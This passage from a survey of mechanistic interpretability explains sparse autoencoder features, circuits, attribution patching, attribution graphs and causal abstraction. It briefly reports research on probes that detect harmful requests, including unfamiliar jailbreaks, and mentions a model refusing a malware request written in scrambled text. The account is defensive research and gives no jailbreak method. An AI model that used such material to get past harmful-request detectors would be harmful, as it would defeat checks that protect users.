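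Together, the unstable directions occupied much the same low-dimensional region of activation space in each run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 true features pointed in all directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 in nearly every run, but a learned feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Researchers can therefore sometimes reuse a claim about a region even when no claim about a single direction would hold.

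A control experiment used an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Few of its features were stable across runs, yet automatic descriptions of them could still score well. An accurate description is therefore poor evidence that another run would find the same feature.

The newest results suggest that one training run may be enough to tell which features will recur in others. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia-70m from three random starts. About 64% of features recurred in all three runs with k = 64, 56% with k = 128 and 3% with k = 256, where most features had almost stopped firing. Six simple statistics from a single run ranked a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency alone. The best single predictor was how close a feature's direction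 lay to its neighbours in the same dictionary. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, features with closer neighbours recurred more often.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers must choose how many features a dictionary will have, and larger dictionaries often split one feature into several. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, became three in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. If splitting only made features more specific, the choice of size would affect only the level of detail.

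Leask and colleagues moved features between dictionaries of different sizes trained on the same layer of GPT-2. Adding some of the larger dictionary's features to the smaller one improved its reconstruction, so the smaller one had been missing information. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features had one for "make sure", while a dictionary of 768 had no close counterpart. The smaller dictionary's reconstruction error was 3.29 where that feature was active and 2.70 elsewhere. Adding other features made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller dictionary already represented the same information in another form.

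Larger dictionaries are more complete, but their entries often combine simpler features. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of coloured shapes. Six features are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, and a blue square activates two of them. If "blue" and "square" are directions at right angles, each with an activation of 1, the L1 penalty is 2. A single "blue square" direction halfway between them needs one activation of √2, or about 1.41. A dictionary with room for all nine combinations can therefore lower its loss by learning a feature for each combination instead of each colour and shape.

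To look for features that combine simpler ones, researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on a dictionary of 49,152 feature directions. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. However, the parts explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions.

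*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a more serious fault, called absorption. In a dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B, one feature fires on words that start with S, but not on "short", where a feature for that word fires instead. Because "short" always starts with S, the autoencoder can add the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and activate one feature instead of two. When Chanin and colleagues removed this direction from the "short" feature, deleting the feature no longer had much effect on the model's spelling of the word, which confirmed that the effect had come from the added direction.

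They also produced absorption deliberately. An autoencoder with four features perfectly recovered four artificial features that were active independently of one another. When one artificial feature could be active only together with a second, more general one, the autoencoder's feature for the general one stopped firing whenever the specific one was present. The researchers proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting, and they found it in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

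Splitting gives a researcher more features to read, but absorption makes a feature's description wrong for some inputs, and the description doesn't indicate which ones. Someone who tested a "starts with S" feature on a few dozen words might never find the exceptions. This matters most if the feature is supposed to track something like deception, because a missed case could be the important one.

### Matching features across models

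Researchers can compare two runs on one model direction by direction because both describe the same activation space. Different models have different spaces. Pythia-70m has 512 numbers per token at each layer and GPT-2 small has 768, so the angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other is undefined. Researchers can instead match features by the texts that activate them. According to Lim and colleagues, *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that feature spaces recur across models, especially in the middle layers. This finding concerns the overall arrangement of features, and many individual features could still lack a match.

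A crosscoder builds the match into training. It reads the activations of two models on the same text, computes one list of features, and has a separate decoder for each model:

f = σ(W_A x_A + W_B x_B + b)

x̂_A = D_A f + b_A

x̂_B = D_B f + b_B

When two models share one dictionary, each feature has a direction in model A and another in model B. If a feature's direction in B has almost zero length, the feature may represent something that only A represents. *SharedSAE* (2026) likewise proposes one dictionary for several language models. But the training imposes a common list of features on the models, so a shared feature doesn't by itself show that they use it in the same way. Showing that requires changing the feature in each model and comparing the effects.

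Features can also appear to match because of how researchers trained the dictionaries. Balagansky and colleagues matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose later learned from Google DeepMind that all the dictionaries used in that work had started from the same random weights, and they think the good matches probably depended on that shared starting point.

A rule about features can transfer between models even when none of the features themselves do. When Lim and colleagues applied their stability predictor from Pythia-70m to a model with 160 million parameters, it did almost as well as a predictor fitted to that model. On GPT-2, it did worse than chance until they rescaled the statistics to suit the new model. It then ranked 77% of pairs correctly, compared with 82% for a predictor fitted to GPT-2.

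### Practical tasks

A set of learned features can be useful even if it is not the only possible set. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful requests to a chatbot. Their baseline was a linear probe, a weighted sum of all the activations in a layer, with weights fitted to labelled examples. They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on different prompts with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply.

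The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. No single learned feature could fit even the training examples. A probe on about 20 features fitted them and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half of the gap. A linear probe on the reconstructed activations also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. The team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had put too much effort into them.

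Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran a broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had made the front page. For each task they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from ordinary probes alone and then from a set that also included probes on learned features. The feature probes did best on validation data for 14 tasks, but including them slightly lowered the average result on test data. Feature probes gave no meaningful advantage with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, and often did worse than an ordinary probe when the test texts differed from the training texts.

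One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in test sentences, some of which were in other languages. The eight features that best separated the training examples included one for objects and materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature improved results on the sentences in other languages, but the same pruning worsened results on another task. The feature descriptions helped explain a failure that the features had not prevented.

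### What defenders reply

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that these experiments do not test how well an autoencoder decomposes a model. Marks argued that even with a perfect dictionary, a probe restricted to a few features might generalise no better than one that uses every activation. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap was still evidence against the features, because either harmful intent wasn't one of the model's concepts or the autoencoder had failed to find it. The same person stressed that the team had changed its mind because of several failed applications and faults such as absorption, as well as this experiment.

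Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use the descriptions to decide which features a classifier may rely on. Marks and colleagues did this with a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the features related to gender without needing examples labelled by gender. Marks concedes that simply deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too.

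*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) distinguishes between concepts researchers already have and those they hope to find. On this view, the negative results concern known concepts, for which researchers can collect labels and train a probe. They cannot label examples of a pattern they have not thought of. For example, the DeepMind team used learned features to quickly discover that its harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also expose such flaws, so the advantage of learned features may be partly speed.

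When researchers use learned features for discovery, they check each one by other means, so it matters little whether another run would list the same features. Omissions matter more, and Paulo and Belrose's results imply that one dictionary omits many features that another would include.

Some of these faults have partial remedies. A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder contains nested dictionaries, and each smaller one must reconstruct the activations on its own. A feature found only in a larger dictionary therefore can't replace the smallest dictionary's "starts with S" feature on the word "short". Smith and colleagues thought this design had made substantial progress on absorption and compound features. To address instability, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several training runs, removed near-duplicates and kept the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training,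 the new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one, but building it requires those several runs.

### Decomposing weights instead of activations

A learned feature describes what a layer represents, but not which weights produce or use it. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore split up the weights. They write each weight matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

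W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ

Each piece measures the incoming activations along one direction, V, and writes the result along another, U. The pieces are trained to add up to the original weights, with only a few necessary for each input. Training also requires the output to stay almost unchanged when any combination of the unnecessary pieces is switched off. An adversarial procedure searches for the combinations that change the output most.

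This last condition discourages splitting. If the method replaced one useful piece with ten specialised copies and marked only one as needed on each input, some of the other nine would stay on during training and make the output too large. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces eightfold in a 67-million-parameter language model, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. They compared this with transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict an MLP block's output from its input. In a transcoder dictionary of about 4,000 features, 57% had more than one match in a dictionary of about 32,000. The comparable figure for the weight pieces was 2.7%.

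However, the pieces were less reproducible across random starts. The average cosine similarity between a piece's direction and its best match in another run was about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a single correct decomposition exists and consider faithfulness to the network more important than agreement between runs. In their own test of faithfulness, the decomposition partly withstood 20 steps of adversarial search, but after 160 steps its outputs bore little relation to the model's.

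The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces it by decomposing only what the model uses on a chosen set of inputs, so it does not produce a full catalogue of the model's mechanisms. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) decomposes activations and weights together, on the grounds that a weight matrix can be decomposed in many ways and the activations show which of them the model uses.

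### Which kinds of reuse this allows

Learned features are most reusable within one model and one published dictionary. Two researchers who look up the same Neuronpedia entry are referring to the same direction, just as they would be with a numbered neuron. A claim that the model itself has the feature needs more evidence, at least a matching feature from a second training run and preferably one in a dictionary of a different size. The direction does not transfer to a new model, but researchers can reuse the training method and search for a feature that fits the same description.

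Reusing a feature as a detector on new text is riskier. If someone can label the concept, a linear probe is usually the better choice. Otherwise, the user has to look for inputs on which the feature should fire but doesn't. These missed inputs also matter when features are combined. Researchers now link learned features into attribution graphs, and an explanation of spelling that relied on the "starts with S" feature would leave out "short", on which the feature doesn't fire.

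## Combining methods to trace computation through a network

Even an accurate list of neurons or learned features does not show how a network computes one from another. To find out, researchers look for circuits, which are small parts of a network whose components and connections together produce a particular behaviour. They combine several methods, with some locating the components involved, others describing them, and others measuring how strongly one component affects the next.

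### Weights between image detectors

In 2020 Olah and other researchers started the Circuits programme. According to Barez and colleagues, it treated networks as interpretable features connected by algorithms that people can understand. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the original definition of a circuit, in which the nodes are directions in activation space and the edges are the weights between them.

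Suppose feature visualisation shows that three channels of an image classifier detect floppy ears, snouts and car wheels, and that a channel in the next layer detects dog heads. If the weights into the dog-head channel are 0.8 from ears, 0.6 from snouts and −0.5 from car wheels, they show how the network builds a dog-head detector from simpler detectors. For an image that activates the three channels at 2, 1 and 0, the dog-head channel receives a total input of 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2. The weights are the same for every image, so this explanation generalises across inputs, unlike a heat map.

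Transformers complicate the approach because how strongly one token affects another depends on attention, which the model recomputes for each text. As a result, no fixed weight connects a neuron at one token to a neuron at another.

### How two attention heads continue a pattern

Elhage and colleagues worked out what to use instead, on toy transformers with at most two layers and no MLP blocks. From each token's residual stream, an attention head computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another token's key determines how much the first token draws on the second. The value carries the information that the head moves. Each list comes from multiplying the stream by a grid of weights, or matrix, and a fourth matrix writes the result back into the stream. The four matrices combine into two:

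attention score of token j for token i = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

information supplied by token j = W_OV xⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V

Here xᵢ is the receiving token's stream and xⱼ is the supplying token's stream. The softmax function turns the scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1, and the head's output is the weighted sum of what the tokens supply. The query-key matrix therefore determines where information comes from, and the output-value matrix determines what the head does with it.

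Attention heads compose when a later head reads what an earlier one wrote. Elhage and colleagues call this Q-, K- or V-composition, depending on whether the earlier output enters the later head's query, key or value. V-composition chains two movements of information, so the pair acts like one additional head. For example, two heads that each move information forward by one token together move it by two. Q- and K-composition change which tokens the later head attends to, and no single head could replace the pair.

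Their main example is the induction head, which continues a pattern. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the head raises the score of B as the next token. Take the text "Aunt Sally met Aunt". A head in the first layer records at each token which token came before it. An induction head in the second layer reads this record as its key and the current token as its query. Suppose that a match scores 4 and anything else 0:

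| Token | Recorded previous token | Score for the last "Aunt" | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aunt | none | 0 | 0.02 |
| Sally | Aunt | 4 | 0.95 |
| met | Sally | 0 | 0.02 |
| Aunt | met | 0 | 0.02 |

The output-value matrix then copies the attended token by raising its score as the next word. If full attention to a token raises that token's score by 2, "Sally" gains about 1.9 and the other words less than 0.1. Without the first head, the second head would have no record of the preceding word to match. A head in a one-layer model can still copy "Sally", but only to places where "Sally" is a plausible next word in general, regardless of which word preceded it the first time.

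Elhage and colleagues tested this account on random tokens repeated in the same order, where ordinary word statistics don't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. They also multiplied out the weights. In every induction head they found, the query-key path mostly matched tokens with themselves and the output-value path mostly raised the attended token's score, as the account predicts. The descriptions of the heads compose, since "records the previous token" and "matches and copies" together give "continues repeated sequences".

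### Patching activations in GPT-2

In a model with more layers, researchers first have to find the heads worth describing. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, did this for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. They studied indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences like "After Mary and John went to a shop, John handed some milk to" with "Mary". They measured the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", before it converts scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

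Activation patching replaces one internal activation with its value on another input and runs the rest of the model as usual. Wang and colleagues took the replacement values from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, none of them repeated. If the logit difference is 3.5 before replacing one head's output and 2.0 afterwards, the effect of the patch is −1.5, so the head carried information needed for the task. Other researchers patch a value from the intact sentence into a run on the altered one and measure how much of the logit difference it restores.

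A head can affect the answer directly or through later heads, and ordinary patching mixes the two. Wang and colleagues therefore introduced path patching, which changes what a head sends to one chosen destination and keeps its old output everywhere else. They first patched the direct paths to the model's output. Three heads in layers 9 and 10 strongly supported the right name, and two heads opposed it. They then patched the paths from all earlier heads into the queries of the three supporting heads, found four more, and worked backwards from there. The circuit they arrived at has 26 heads in seven classes:

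| Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went", after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" to this token |
| Duplicate token | Second "John" | Draw on the first "John" and signal a repetition |
| Induction | Second "John" | Draw on "went" and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | Final "to" | Draw on the second "John" and steer the name movers away from both occurrences |
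| Name mover | Final "to" | Draw on "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | Final "to" | Lower the score of the name they draw on |
| Backup name mover | Final "to" | Copy the name when researchers disable the name movers |

Patching shows that a head affects the answer but not what the head does, so Wang and colleagues added other methods. Attention patterns showed that the name movers gave "Mary" an average weight of 0.59, though these patterns alone could not show that the heads affect the answer. To test whether the heads copy names, the researchers fed name tokens through each head's output-value matrix and checked whether the same name was among the top five predictions. It was more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

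The steps also pass the check for composing methods, because finding a different set of name movers in the first step would have changed what the second step searched for. A mistake in the first step would therefore carry over to the rest. For example, a search of the intact model can miss the backup heads, which do little until someone disables the name movers. Wang and colleagues also left out the MLP blocks. Disabling any single block after the first did little harm, but disabling all of them made the task impossible. Their circuit did well on several tests but failed the hardest ones.

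### A cheaper estimate with gradients

Patching needs a separate run for every component. In GPT-2 small, patching each head once takes 144 runs, and patching each head at each of 15 tokens takes 2,160. Patching every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B takes roughly 459,000 runs for a single pair of sentences.

Attribution patching estimates all these effects together. Let M be the output measure, a the activation and δ the change that the patch would make. For a small change, the output moves by about the gradient times the change:

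M(a + δ) ≈ M(a) + δ × gradient of M at a

effect of the patch = M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ δ × gradient of M at a

If the component's output is a list of numbers, the estimate is the sum of each number's change times its gradient. Running the model once on each of the two inputs gives every δ, and one backward pass gives every gradient. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied the estimate to edges and removed the least important ones. On average across its tasks, this recovered circuits better than the slower automated methods that actually patched the model.

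The two-neuron network from the beginning shows how the estimate can be wrong. With pixels of 0.5 and 0.8, neuron A has an activation of 0.4 and the output is max(0, 3 × 0.4 − 0.5) = 0.7. On a second image, with pixels of 0.3 and 0.8, A is 0. Patching this value into the first run changes the output to max(0, −0.5) = 0, so the true effect is −0.7. Attribution patching estimates −0.4 × 3 = −1.2, because the gradient at 0.4 doesn't account for neuron B switching off before A reaches 0. For a smaller patch, from 0.4 to 0.3, B stays on and the estimate matches the true effect of −0.3.

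This estimate uses the same arithmetic as the early saliency maps, but applies it to activations inside the network. When the replacement value is 0, δ is −a, and the estimate is the negative of activation times gradient, the rule that *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used in 2018. The same rule applied to a pixel instead of an activation is gradient times input. Later researchers also adopted the fixes that others had devised for saliency maps.

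One of these is integrated gradients, which Hanna and other researchers combined with edge attribution patching in 2024 to create EAP-IG. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), they wanted more faithful circuits. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points on the straight line between the two inputs, which requires a separate gradient calculation for each point. In the example, five evenly spaced points give A values of 0.36, 0.28, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04. The gradients there are 3, 3, 3, 0 and 0, which average 1.8, so the estimate is −0.4 × 1.8 = −0.72, close to the true −0.7.

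Relevance patching (RelP) borrows from layer-wise relevance propagation. It multiplies the change in activation by a relevance signal instead of a gradient (Li and Subramani, 2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*). The rules that pass this signal backwards preserve its total from one layer to the next, and the method needs only one backward pass.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error in the plain estimate to the network's later response to a patch, rather than to the patched component itself. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. They propose adding the next term of the approximation:

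effect ≈ δ × gradient + ½ × δ² × curvature

For M = a² and a patch from 1 to 2, the gradient and curvature are both 2. The plain estimate is 2, and the corrected estimate is 2 + 1 = 3, which equals the true effect. Users can tell from the ratio of the correction to the plain estimate, here 0.5, which estimates to distrust, and correct only those. With the patch split into five steps, the method cut the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B, where integrated gradients would have taken about 25 days of processor time per task. However, the method relies on smooth functions. In the two-neuron network, the curvature at 0.4 is zero, so the correction would leave the estimate at −1.2.

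Two ways of approximating the same experiment can produce mostly different circuits, even when the model, the task and the definition of a circuit are the same. Li and Subramani ran EAP-IG and RelP on six tasks and five models and kept the top 10% of heads and MLP blocks for each example. They measured the overlap between the two methods' circuits as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 0.23, which is what two circuits of 24 components each would have if they shared nine. EAP-IG's circuits for two *different* tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

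### Attribution graphs

Whole attention heads and MLP blocks take part in many unrelated behaviours. Learned features are more specific, but ordinary sparse autoencoders describe activations and leave the nonlinear steps between them in place. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reports an early solution that replaces the MLP blocks with transcoders, so the effects between features become linear once the attention weights are fixed. The researchers used it on GPT-2 circuits for brackets, induction and indirect objects.

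Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, extended this approach to a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They then built a replacement model by substituting these features for the MLP neurons. For an 18-layer research model, the largest replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, excluding prompts where the original was wrong or gave its prediction a probability above 80%.

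To study one prompt more closely, they made two further changes. They added error terms, which supply whatever the features fail to reconstruct, and they held the attention weights and the model's normalisation steps at their original values. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the original output on that prompt. Between features, everything is now linear:

edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

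input to t = sum of all edges into t

The weight is again a gradient, this time of the target feature's input, so the edge is still activation times gradient. The linear approximation is now exact inside the local replacement model, but the method is still approximate because it relies on this model working like the original.

A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph with an algorithm. It converts the edges into each node to shares that add up to 1, multiplies the shares along every path, and adds up the paths. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature gets 75% of its input from "Dallas" and 25% from an error term. A "say Austin" feature gets 50% of its input from "Texas", 37.5% from "say a capital" and 12.5% directly from "Dallas":

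influence of "Dallas" on "say Austin" = 0.125 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.5

The algorithm keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, typically a tenth of all nodes. The researchers set this threshold by hand and call it arbitrary. On one prompt, raising it from 80% to 95% increased the graph from 55 nodes to 236. The researchers also grouped related features by hand because no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed.

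### From hypotheses to interventions

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces its answers. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed one route from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", and a shortcut that bypassed "Texas". To test the longer route, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features that they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The answer changed to "Sacramento". They had labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of any intervention, so the labels are less likely to have been fitted to the results.

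In a second case, the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and ended the second line with "rabbit". The graph for "rabbit" included "rabbit" and "habit" features at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and added a "green" feature, the probability of the last word changed only if they did so at the line break. A list of features could have shown that "rabbit" was active there, but the graph connected it to the later output, and the intervention confirmed that this connection mattered. Lindsey and colleagues found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

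Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model added 36 and 59 along parallel routes, one for the last digit and others for the approximate size. Features for the last digits 6 and 9 fed a feature for "6 + 9", which fed one for sums ending in 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so the last digit was wrong but the size stayed about right. The experiments supported the division into routes, but the answers did not always match what the feature labels suggested. Suppressing the features for a last digit of 9 gave 91, whereas the labels suggested a last digit of 2, from adding 6 to itself.

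### Where errors enter the graphs

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them insight they found satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from these successes, and they say that even in those cases their explanations cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the loss occurs when learned features replace neurons. In one example, a model refused a malware request that was written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal. Missing features interrupt the trace in the same way. Researchers can also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook a "6 + 9" feature for one that represented any sum ending in 5, and discovered the mistake only because they could test every two-digit addition.

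Grouping by hand introduces more uncertainty. The researchers collected twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. An analyst can group the various features under "say during", but which features belong there depends on the prompt, which makes graphs hard to compare.

Applying the findings to the original model is another weak point. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. The long chains in a graph, which the method was meant to reveal, are therefore less well supported than the short links.

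Holding attention fixed causes the most striking failure. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the graph shows that the earlier "Sally" raised the score of "Sally" as the next word. It doesn't show why the model drew on that word, which Elhage and colleagues had explained in 2021. Ameisen and colleagues accept that this could count as a regression. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed the model copying the letter B but not how it had recognised 1945 as correct.

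### Adding attention back

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) soon extended the graphs by explaining attention patterns through interactions between features. Methods that decompose weights are another solution because they can split a head's query, key and value matrices separately. For instance, a graph by Bushnaq and colleagues shows two pieces of the key matrix at an opening angle bracket, which indicate two reasons for attending to it. One piece is part of a general tendency to attend to the previous token, and the other moves information at formatting boundaries.

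*Weights Read and Write Features* returns to the indirect object circuit with a similar decomposition. It uses attribution patching to choose among the weight pieces, and finds pieces for "John" and for names in general in a head that passes information to the next token. Later in the circuit, two pieces account for most of the attention back to that token, one for names and one for a token that follows a name. Editing these two removed the induction pattern entirely. Wang and colleagues had identified the heads involved, and this analysis identifies which parts of a head's weights are responsible.

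Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, aim to answer three questions with one graph: which components affect which, by what route, and which input tokens mattered. Existing tools answer them separately and on different assumptions, so users cannot compare the scores. Chen and colleagues write heads and MLP blocks in the same form:

output = sum over entries of (selection × value)

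For an attention head, the entries are tokens and the selections are attention weights. For an MLP block, the entries are neurons, the selections are their activations, and the values are their output weights. The method, UNPACK, fixes the selections computed for one prompt. It starts with each component's contribution to the answer's score and divides this credit backwards, step by step, until it reaches the input tokens. At a head, it also credits whatever shaped the query and key, so the attribution includes what determined the attention weights. UNPACK needs no training, gradients or patching.

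Dividing credit in proportion to contributions is unstable when the contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 1.0 and −0.9, their sum is 0.1, and simple division assigns them 10 times and −9 times the available credit. UNPACK keeps the divisor at or above 0.8 times the sum of the absolute values, which is 1.52 here, so the shares become about 0.66 and −0.59. This makes the shares more stable, but they no longer add up to 1. By convention, UNPACK also gives the query, key and value routes a third of the credit each. Chen and colleagues report that the results were stable across the settings they tried.

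On 100 indirect object prompts, the graph recovered all three of the tested connections from the 2022 circuit. The expected type of head appeared at least 95% of the time, with a median rank of 3 or better among the heads above the first layer. The graph also distinguished between routes, with S-inhibition heads ranking first among the inputs to the name movers' queries but only tenth among the inputs to their keys. In models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, ranking components by their connection scores gave much the same order as ranking them by the damage from cutting those connections.

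The shared graph also explains why two occurrences of the same word received different scores. For the wrong answer "John", the first "John" in the sentence received 22.2% of the positive credit and the second received 7.3%. The routes through the graph show that S-inhibition heads read the second occurrence and suppress the name. A heat map of token scores could show the difference, but not this mechanism.

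Credit measures what a component contributed, which can differ from what would change without it. Chen and colleagues found that components in the first layer received high credit on every prompt, including prompts with no repeated name. When they removed the repetition, most of the known circuit components appeared much less often among the inputs to the relevant heads, while the first-layer components appeared about as often as before. This comparison separates components specific to the task from those that act as a constant background, but it requires a matching prompt without the task. They had no such prompt for a second circuit, which completes a range of years with a later year, so they could not separate the two groups there.

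## When explanations of the parts add up to an explanation of the whole

Someone who publishes a circuit claims that each part does what its label describes and that the parts together produce the behaviour. Checking each label separately does not establish the second claim, because labels that are each roughly right can still predict the wrong output when combined. Researchers have proposed two theories of when the inference from parts to whole is valid. Causal abstraction tests whether the network works like a simple algorithm chosen in advance. Compositional interpretability starts with the network and looks for a way to divide it into parts that people can describe briefly.

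### Swapping a partial sum between two inputs

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, introduce their method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A person might add x and y first and then add z. To claim that the network does the same, one needs the algorithm and a map from its variables to places in the network:

| Variable in the algorithm | Place in the network |
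|---|---|
| Partial sum, x + y | Location 1 |
| Copy of z | Location 2 |
| Partial sum + z | Output |

An interchange intervention tests the map. Run the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6), copy the activations at location 1 from the second run into the first, and let the first run finish. If location 1 holds the partial sum, then:

predicted output = (4 + 5) + 3 = 12

The swap itself is activation patching, but here the algorithm predicts the exact output beforehand.

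A single correct prediction is weak evidence. Suppose the network instead adds y and z first and keeps that sum at location 1. The swap then gives 1 + (5 + 6), which is also 12, because x and z both differ by 3 between the two inputs. With (4, 5, 9) as the second input, the original hypothesis predicts 12 and the alternative predicts 15. Geiger and colleagues therefore require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs, which for three digits from 0 to 9 means a million ordered pairs. The same requirement applies to location 2, where copying the value from (4, 5, 6) into the run on (1, 2, 3) should give 1 + 2 + 6 = 9. If all the predictions hold, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

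Later versions of the test also replace the values at several locations at once. Taking the value at location 1 from the run on (4, 5, 6) and the value at location 2 from the run on (7, 8, 9) should give 9 + 9 = 18, whatever the original input was. If the output is 18, the descriptions of the two locations compose, since together they predict what the network does with values combined from different runs.

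Trained networks rarely pass every swap, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. In 2021 Geiger and colleagues used a stricter measure on BERT, an early transformer, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences were logically intricate, like "every baker eats no bread". BERT got 88% right, compared with 46% for an older type of network. For each step of a logical algorithm, Geiger and colleagues took 1,000 examples and searched for the largest subset within which every swap matched the prediction. For almost every step, the subset was sizeable for BERT and much smaller for the older network. The explanation is valid only within those subsets, and the method doesn't show what BERT does on the other examples.

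In the same experiment, probes could read the logical relation between two phrases at nearly every place the researchers tried, but swaps affected the answer in the predicted way at only a few of them.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to variables spread over overlapping sets of neurons, as learned features are. It also expresses activation patching, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and several other methods in the theory's terms, so researchers from different traditions can state what each method's result implies about a network. Researchers still have to propose the algorithm themselves. This is easy for addition, but nobody has a complete candidate for how a chatbot writes a poem.

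### Separating the wiring from what the parts compute

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) therefore addresses the earlier step of finding the parts. It uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things combine, but its main ideas can be stated without the mathematics.

They describe a model's wiring separately from its behaviour. The wiring is a diagram of boxes and the connections between them. In the adding network, one box receives x and y, and a second receives the first box's output and z. The behaviour is the function each box computes, which in this network is addition. A network that multiplies three numbers could have the same wiring.

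One can explain a box either by labelling it according to its place in the diagram or by examining the function it computes and describing that. Gauderis and colleagues require both methods to give the same description. If the diagram suggests the label "adds x and y" but the box computes x + 2y, the label fails this check. Without the check, a label might reflect only what the analyst expected to find. Like a saliency map, a description of the overall behaviour alone cannot distinguish models that work differently inside.

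Agreement alone is too weak a condition, because "a mathematical function" is a correct description of every box. A reader must also be able to reconstruct each box's function from its description, to within a tolerance ε that the user chooses:

distance between the real part and the reconstructed part ≤ ε, for every part

Many explanations can meet this condition, and Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest. They measure length in bits and split the total in two:

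description length = bits for the explanation + bits to correct its errors

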